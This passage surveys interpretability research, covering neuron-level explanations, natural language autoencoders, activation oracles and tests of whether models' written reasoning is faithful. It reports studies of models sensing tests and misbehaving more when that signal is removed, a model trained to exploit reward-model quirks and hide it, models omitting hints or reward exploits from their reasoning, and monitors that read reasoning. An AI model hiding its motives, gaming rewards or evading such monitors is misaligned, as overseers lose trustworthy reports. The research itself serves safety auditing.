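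Pushing 20 neurons far from their normal values might disrupt many answers, so trying to produce a particular wrong answer is a more informative test. When the researchers changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported a chosen digit, the network answered with that digit about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. Six digits were below 60%. The rates rose to between 60% and 80% for every digit in a network trained to have stronger reasons for its answers. That network also resisted deliberately misleading noise better, with 78.6% accuracy at one noise level compared with 69.9% for ordinary training.

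The method also worked on a small language model that classified film reviews. Reversing the five neurons that most strongly supported "positive", and setting the five that most opposed it to their average, changed the answer from positive to negative in 97.9% of cases. The strengths therefore identify neurons that affect the output, but a different set of neurons, with a different interpretation, might have passed the same tests.

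### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for computing XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

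Researchers often test which algorithm a network uses by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose they think a network computes exclusive-or by checking for "at least one" and "not both", and that a certain neuron represents "at least one". They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but give that neuron the activation it has for 0 and 0. In the algorithm, "at least one" is now false, so the output should change from 1 to 0. The score is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

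Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms, and both scored perfectly in the same network. Each also fitted several groups of neurons. They then reversed the order, first looking for a circuit (a part of the network that produces the right outputs on its own) and then interpreting its neurons. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The explanations were incompatible because they described different intermediate steps or put the same steps in different places.

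*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem gets worse when the mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables can take any form. In the loan example, each of the four kinds of applicant might produce a different pattern of activations. A mapping that lists these patterns could assign any meaning to each one, making the network appear to follow almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs. The researcher would then credit the network with computation that the mapping performs. With flexible mappings, Sutter and colleagues reached scores of over 80% on untrained networks with random parameters.

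Restricting the mapping makes a good score informative again. Most researchers assume, often without saying so, that networks encode information linearly. Under this assumption, each variable corresponds to a direction in the activations, as the three concepts did in the two-neuron network. The mapping may only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, so it can't carry out much of the algorithm. But a linear mapping will miss any information the network stores in a more complicated way, and a mapping flexible enough to find that information may also find things that aren't there. Méloux and colleagues required each variable to have its own separate neurons and still found several explanations, which suggests that restricting the mapping won't always leave only one.

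Another safeguard is to try the same method on a network with random parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders and tests based on intervention can produce plausible explanations even of random networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, name this problem after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time showed apparent responses to emotion in the fish's brain. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives.

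How much it matters that a network has several correct explanations depends on the question. All correct explanations of the XOR network agree about what it outputs and what would change the output, so having several makes no difference to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. An investigator may instead ask about an intermediate step, such as whether a lending model estimates the harm to borrowers or the profit from them. If both interpretations pass every test, the investigator has no grounds for choosing between them.

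### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Some researchers who had hoped to explain whole networks now pursue narrower goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. The obstacles it listed included superposition and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may also compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly work through long series of steps with outside tools, which makes their computation far more complicated.

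The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' readable components to work better on unfamiliar data, but this seems to have been mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as components that track whether a model knows about a person. The team now thinks it is better to build a dataset when someone can already state the question they want to investigate.

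Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misconduct in certain tests had fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern associated with being tested by comparing the model's activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%. The experiment identified one cause of the good behaviour but did not fully explain it. The team acknowledges that it is hard to be sure in such cases that the change had no other effect on the model.

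*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might prove useful, and proposes judging it by its results on practical tasks. One reply objected that researchers can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its results within ten years.

Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, including tools that describe activations in sentences. His reasons have more to do with urgency. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch misconduct.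 People investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems also needed to know what had driven its decisions. A partial account can sometimes answer such questions about causes in particular cases.

### The return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that networks had been readable all along and that Cammarata and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. He had helped find the best-known example, an image model that seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. He now thinks that no later part of the network retrieves that information. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, which raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

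Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one job and grew into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letter sequence "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

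Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then experimented on another Qwen model. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they disabled neurons and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

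Examining what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what activates it, may explain part of the earlier confusion about neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron responds to texts about password cracking and the Bible. In both it makes the word "John" more likely, because there is a password tool called John the Ripper and a Gospel of John. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

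*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found practical uses for these neurons. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

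In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors argues that compression is needed much more there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, many neurons could be readable even though the information passing between them is in superposition.

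If neurons are as readable as Goodfire believes, two obstacles on Google DeepMind's list become less serious. Researchers wouldn't have to untangle the neurons first or use a second model that could introduce errors. But self-repair would still complicate experiments, and a model's work would still extend over thousands of steps.

The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all of them. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model could do without the weakest 92% of the activations they tested. In the new study, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

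Reading that many labels at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. A particular decision may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai cites 2025 work by the research organisation Transluce that found small circuits of neurons can be faithful. But to explain a refused loan this way, someone would have to select the neurons that mattered, and several selections might fit equally well.

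## Translating internal activity into sentences and back

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in prose instead of labeling single neurons. It consists of two language models, one that describes a list of activations in a few sentences and one that tries to rebuild the list from those sentences alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Nobody knows the correct description of a list of activations, so they had no correct examples to train on and instead counted a description as good if the second model could recover the original activations from it.

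### The round trip

The researchers take the numbers in a model's residual stream at one token, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They adapt two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the numbers in place of a word in a fixed prompt and generates four or five short snippets about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces its own list of numbers.

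Training adjusts both copies to minimise the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original list, z is the text, and AR(z) is the list that the reconstructor builds from the text. The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of all the original lists. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

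The lending network with two neurons illustrates what an intermediate score can mean. Its activations were 1 and 0 for missed payments alone, −0.5 and 0.87 for high debt alone, and −0.5 and −0.87 for a short job history alone. If these three kinds of applicant are equally common, the mean is 0 and 0, and each list is at a squared distance of about 1 from it. Suppose the verbaliser writes "missed payments" for the first kind and "money worries" for the other two. The reconstructor can reproduce the first list exactly. For "money worries", its best output is the midpoint of the other two lists, −0.5 and 0, which gives a squared error of about 0.75 each time. The loss is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5, so the FVE is 0.5.

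Training was unstable when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser had never been given activations in place of a word and wrote nonsense. They therefore trained both copies on summaries first. To make the summaries, they cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the information a language model would need there to predict the next words. One passage stopped in the middle of the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", and Claude noted in its summary that the name had to be completed. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activations at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

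The rest of the training needs no summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and the reconstructor turns them back into numbers. The reward for each description is the negative of the squared error in its reconstruction. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to match the original numbers more closely. The finished pairs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

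### What keeps the text readable

The reconstruction loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even whether it is in English. The two copies could score well by developing a private code, or the verbaliser could repeat the passage so that the reconstructor could process it again. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The warm start ensures that the verbaliser begins by writing coherent prose. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also penalise it more the further its choice of words departs from what it learned in the warm start. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy a long passage, although some quote a sentence or two.

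The researchers looked for a hidden code by rewording descriptions, shuffling the snippets and translating the text into French. These changes should break a code that depends on particular words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, as expected, because this removes information. The writing did get steadily worse, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a code would probably emerge with enough further training.

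Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested two publicly released pairs for private conventions by giving each reconstructor the other pair's descriptions. The outside reconstructor did as well as the original on the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, but somewhat worse on those for Gemma-3-12B. So the Gemma-3-12B pair had developed some usage that an outside reconstructor would miss.

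### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

The strongest evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting lists of numbers, and added a scaled version of that difference to Claude's activations at the line break.

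When the change was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that compared the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may only have made Claude more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Claude a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and added the difference to the activations in the same way. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when they added random numbers to the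 activations.

The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Claude held before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker reading. The difference between the two lists carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. What the researchers changed clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. Claude's behaviour in this experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

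### Tracing strange behaviour to its source

Descriptions have been most convincing when they suggested a hypothesis that investigators could check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude took the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

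This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated a user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. These were evidence in their own right, so nobody had to rely on the descriptions.

In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool, and an attribution graph supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive the user. Someone who read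 only the description at that token could easily have concluded that Claude meant to deceive the user.

### False details and reliable themes

Descriptions often include things that aren't in the text the model was reading. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a passage on Korean royal records, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Both are confabulations, though the second fits the subject.

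Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to compare individual claims with the original text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other specifics. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to details that recur.

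Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, although one might expect this difference to reduce it. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting a false claim related to the subject also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. They take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the right numbers, as true claims usually are.

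*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the problem can get worse during training. In its tests of the standard method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. It attributes this partly to asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. In the lending network, the best guess for "high debt or a short job history" is −0.5 and 0. A description of an applicant whose activations are −0.5 and 0 would lead to the same guess, so the standard reward gives both descriptions the same score. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, and this curbed the growth of false details in three families of models.

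These measurements cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The rate of false claims about the model's own processing is unknown.

### Unspoken suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic has used the method to look for things that Claude represents but doesn't write. In a safety test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but one description of its internal activity read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of cases when testing for destructive actions during programming, although Claude never expressed it there. The figure was 26% on a well-known programming benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

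Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded as it should. It rose when they added a pattern associated with being tested to Claude's activations, and fell when they subtracted the pattern. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. But the activations could be tracking the artificial wording of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and in either case the measure would respond to these changes in the same way.

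In an auditing experiment, the researchers planted the cause of a model's odd behaviour, so they knew the right answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks of the models that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the behaviour. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

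Even with this improvement, the agent failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions helped it connect the quirks to a common motive but did not help it find significantly more of them. When the agent could search the documents containing the invented study, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it does so in answer to a question from the questioner. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to bring quantum mechanics into a logical paradox. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and must describe how the chatbot engages the user. Other training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before and after the activation.

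This lets investigators ask about exactly what interests them, but the question can also hint at an answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may produce a plausible answer without using the activations. Investigators looking into the stray Russian replies also wouldn't have known to ask that question at the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle was asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a story about memorable brand names. Their simple training method may have made these faults worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that better training data, activations from more layers and other changes made oracles much more pleasant to use but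 only marginally more capable.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a small check of whether an oracle could spot a model's mistakes. A model had given fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle marked three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. The check covered a single answer, so it is weak evidence about oracles in general, but it illustrates why they need to be compared with simpler methods.

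One objection to both oracles and natural language autoencoders is text inversion: a model may work out from the activations what text the original model was reading, and then comment on that text as any reader could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with twelve models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions differed depending on which word the model was hiding, and the prompt cannot explain the difference because it was the same each time. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered one and had the verbaliser describe the result, which revealed the secret word for most of their models.

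*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds evidence about traits that a model picks up but cannot report well. One test used English essays by people with nine native languages. The experimenters asked the model Qwen3-8B about traits such as the writer's native language, using 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

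### What a successful round trip proves

If the reconstructor can recover the activations, the text must carry information about them, but the words may not mean what a reader would take them to mean. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "high debt" for applicants who had only missed payments, and "missed payments" for those who had only high debt. If the reconstructor had learned to undo the swap, the FVE would be just as high, but a loan officer reading the descriptions would be wrong about both groups.

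Denamganaï proves in general that exchanging the meanings of words in this way leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and the warm start makes a wholesale exchange unlikely. But in an experiment that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner started a pair of models on implausible descriptions instead of sensible ones. That pair reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard pair, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%.

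Šekrst and Geld make a related argument about individual sentences. A description might read, "This applicant has missed payments and high debt, and the model is trying to spare her from ruin." The first half identifies the activations and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second half adds a motive. If the motive makes no difference to the reconstruction, the verbaliser could just as well have written that the model is protecting the bank's money. If it improves the reconstruction, the verbaliser is rewarded for including it, whether or not the motive is real.

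They suggest reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing claims about motives with the editing method from the rhyme experiment. The bank would change "spare her from ruin" to "protect the bank's money" and check whether the rebuilt numbers change. If they don't, the reconstruction doesn't support the claim. If they do, the bank can add the difference between the two sets of numbers to the model's activations and see how it then treats an applicant who would pay penalty fees for years without defaulting. A model that had been sparing borrowers from ruin should become more willing to lend to her. The reward experiment suggests that even a positive result would have more than one interpretation.

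Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn from the descriptions. The reader, a language model, had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set with up to eight false ones, each with one or two altered claims. One false account changed an adventure about shifting between realities into one about time travel. A score of 0% meant that the reader did no better than with a description from another conversation, and 100% meant that it always chose correctly. Readers scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but about 12% with the descriptions for Qwen and 25% with those for Gemma. They could still usually tell which of several different conversations a description came from.

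An activation oracle did no better, scoring 19% for Gemma. It had to respond to the general request "Describe this text" at a layer it hadn't been trained on, so this wasn't a test of oracles at their best. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage, because each reader saw the description of only one token. Anthropic advises looking for claims that recur.

In the last experiment, Denamganaï comes closest to asking for the reason behind a decision. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect when it had, so the activations contained evidence about the cause. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of that evidence from them.

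### Use in production monitors

The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, and the computation this takes was an obstacle to wider use when the method appeared. In May 2026 Anthropic considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the limit for describing every token of a single transcript at around ten thousand tokens.

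By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text formed the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. They can still be useful as one of several alarms, because investigators can follow up a suspicious theme even if some details are false.

A monitor can also miss what it is meant to detect. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than its writing did. The researchers had described only 50 tokens from responses that ran to several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion left it out, so finding no sign of a motive in the descriptions is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

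## Experiments on the reasons models give for their own answers

Asking a model for its reasons is much easier than translating its activations into text. Anyone can ask a language model why it would refuse an applicant and get a fluent answer in seconds, and many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. But the reasons may just be the ones a person would give, like Claude's explanation that it carried the 1.

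### Explanations built to sound human

In 2017 Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Larry Chan and Mark Riedl set out to produce explanations of this kind. They called their method AI rationalization and defined it as explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. Their program played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. It chose each move by comparing numerical estimates of how well the game would go after each option.

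The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played. They then trained a neural network to translate a position and a move into the kind of remark a player would make, for instance that the frog is waiting for a gap between the cars. The network never received the numbers the game-playing program used to choose its move, so it would have given the same explanation for a second program that made the same move in the same position for different reasons.

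The researchers also showed people three versions of the game-playing character: one that gave these remarks, one that only announced its moves, and one that displayed its numbers. People were most satisfied with the remarks, although only the numbers were related to how the program chose its moves. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this. They wanted ordinary users to feel comfortable working beside a machine, and left accurate accounts of its workings to other methods. A bank's chatbot could explain loan decisions in the same way, and customers could not tell that the explanations were unrelated to how the decisions were made.

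### A cue that the model does not mention

With a language model, nobody knows in advance whether an explanation is of this kind. So experimenters introduce one cause of the answer themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they arranged the stockings. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. When the answer changes to match the cue, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

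Miles Turpin and colleagues made the design well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. One cue was a remark by the user suggesting an answer. For another cue, the researchers rearranged the solved examples that came before the question so that the right answer was always option A.

In one test, a model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. It is, because Rooney was a footballer and "the eighteen" is the 18-yard box in front of the goal. With ordinary examples, the model wrote that shooting from outside the box is part of football and chose "plausible". When the correct answer to every example was A, and A stood for "implausible" in the question about Rooney, the model wrote that the phrase is uncommon in football and that "eighteen"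 probably refers to a yard line in another sport, then chose A. The position of the correct answers in the examples had changed the model's verdict, and the model had supported the new verdict with a false claim about football.

Cues like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer matching the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

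They also gave the models short passages in which weak evidence pointed to one of two people, who differed in a characteristic such as race, and then swapped the evidence between them. In some cases a model accused the same person both times. Its explanations relied on a piece of evidence in one version and dismissed it in the other, and neither mentioned the stereotype that its answers followed. Each explanation looked reasonable on its own. Schauer's point that giving a reason commits the giver to treating other cases alike reveals the problem when the two are compared, but a person who receives only one explanation can't make that comparison.

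### Reasoning models and their hints

The models in that study wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and rewarded them for reaching correct answers, which might make their written reasoning more informative. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. One was a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another was the answer itself, placed in data attached to the question. A third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, along with the answer found there.

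A model's answers vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, so some changes would happen without any hint. The researchers corrected for this. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with four options each and never picks the option that the hint will favour. When it sees the hint, it switches to that option in 40 cases, and in 10 cases it switches to one of the other two. Random switching thus accounts for about five changes per option, so the hint probably caused only 35 of the 40. In general, if p is the rate of switching to the hinted option, q the rate of switching to any other, and n the number of options, the hint accounts for a share of

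1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

which here is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 14 of the 40 cases, the raw disclosure rate is 35% and the corrected one is 35%/0.875 = 40%.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Both disclosed hints more often than models from the same companies without this kind of training. For hints that a model should not have used, such as the stolen answer, the rates were only 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Disclosure was also less common on harder questions.

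Chen and colleagues then trained a model further on tasks with checkable answers, to see whether heavier use of reasoning would make it more open about the reasons for its answers. Disclosure improved at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, they trained models in settings with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Some wrote long justifications for the wrong answer instead.

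A model's explanation can omit an influence without being deceptive, because training may never have rewarded the model for listing influences. Similarly, a person who takes a professor's advice on a quiz might not think it worth writing down. But whether or not the omission is deceptive, it misleads applicants and auditors. If a language model refuses a loan because of an earlier note in the file that reads "probably refuse", and its reasoning discusses only income and debt, they will dispute the wrong thing.

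Even when a model does mention the cue, this confirms only that part of its account, as with the hospital tag on the X-rays.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They stopped a model's reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full reasoning, the later sentences did not produce that answer. The researchers also had a second model put a mistake into one step and let the first model continue from there. In a loan decision, this might mean changing "her repayments take up 1,200 euros of the 3,000 she earns" to "300 euros of the 3,000". A model whose decision depends on that step should now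 be more willing to lend.

The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer about 44% of the time, averaged over the possible cut points. On easy science questions, it changed the answer only about 2% of the time, so the model had hardly used its reasoning. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than a medium-sized one did, probably because they could find the answer without it.

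Two further changes ruled out some alternative explanations. Accuracy did not improve when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, so the extra computation a model gets from writing more text before it answers does not by itself explain the benefit. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they reworded the reasoning, which would have destroyed any information hidden in the exact phrasing. Where reasoning helped, then, the benefit seems to have come from its ordinary content.

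These tests measure something different from the cue experiments, and a model can pass one and fail the other. In the Rooney case, the answer may well have depended on the false statement about football, and the model might have chosen "plausible" if someone had corrected that statement. The reasoning would then have affected the answer, even though the order of the options determined the content of the reasoning. A stable answer is also hard to interpret. If a planted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used that step, or it may have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it.

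### When the task needs the writing

Some researchers concluded that the cue experiments had tested the wrong cases. A model can follow a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without any reasoning, so it doesn't have to mention the hint in what it writes. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished between a chain of thought that rationalises an answer and one that computes it. A model that cannot do a task without intermediate steps has to write them down, where a reader can see them. When the researchers made harmful tasks difficult enough to require this, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning and looks for misconduct.

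The research organisation METR repeated the hint experiment in the same year with hints that took work to use. Such a hint might say that the correct option's number is the remainder when 8 × 13 + 5 is divided by 4. The model then has to calculate the sum, 109, and the remainder, 1, to find the answer. When a hint was too complex for a model to use in one step, the model's reasoning almost always showed it working the hint out. Even when the reasoning did not properly acknowledge a hint, a reader could often tell from it that the model had used the hint.

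This reply gives good grounds for trusting the steps of a long calculation, but not for trusting a stated motive, which no calculation requires. A model that works out an applicant's repayments on the page must rely on the figures it writes there, but it can leave out why it looked for grounds to refuse her. Ordinary decisions may also be too easy to require written steps. A recent language model can combine two facts, such as missed payments and high debt, without writing anything down, so whatever it writes about a case like the loan example could have no effect on its decision.

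Models can also do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half of the time without written reasoning. This time has been doubling roughly once a year, and even the slow end of the estimate implies that models will do almost ten minutes' worth of human work without writing by 2030. With written reasoning, the equivalent time for software tasks has doubled about twice as fast, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. That supports the view that written reasoning contributes to models' answers on hard problems, though fewer problems are hard enough to require it as models improve.

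### Shorter reasoning in the models of 2026

By late 2026 two developers had reported this shift in their own models. Lindsey wrote in December that Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI had published a more detailed account in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by how well a monitor can infer what each model did from its chain of thought. Some tests are cue experiments, in which the monitor has to tell whether an added hint influenced the answer. In others, it has to identify which of the few workable methods the model used to solve a problem. In still others, it has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its task.

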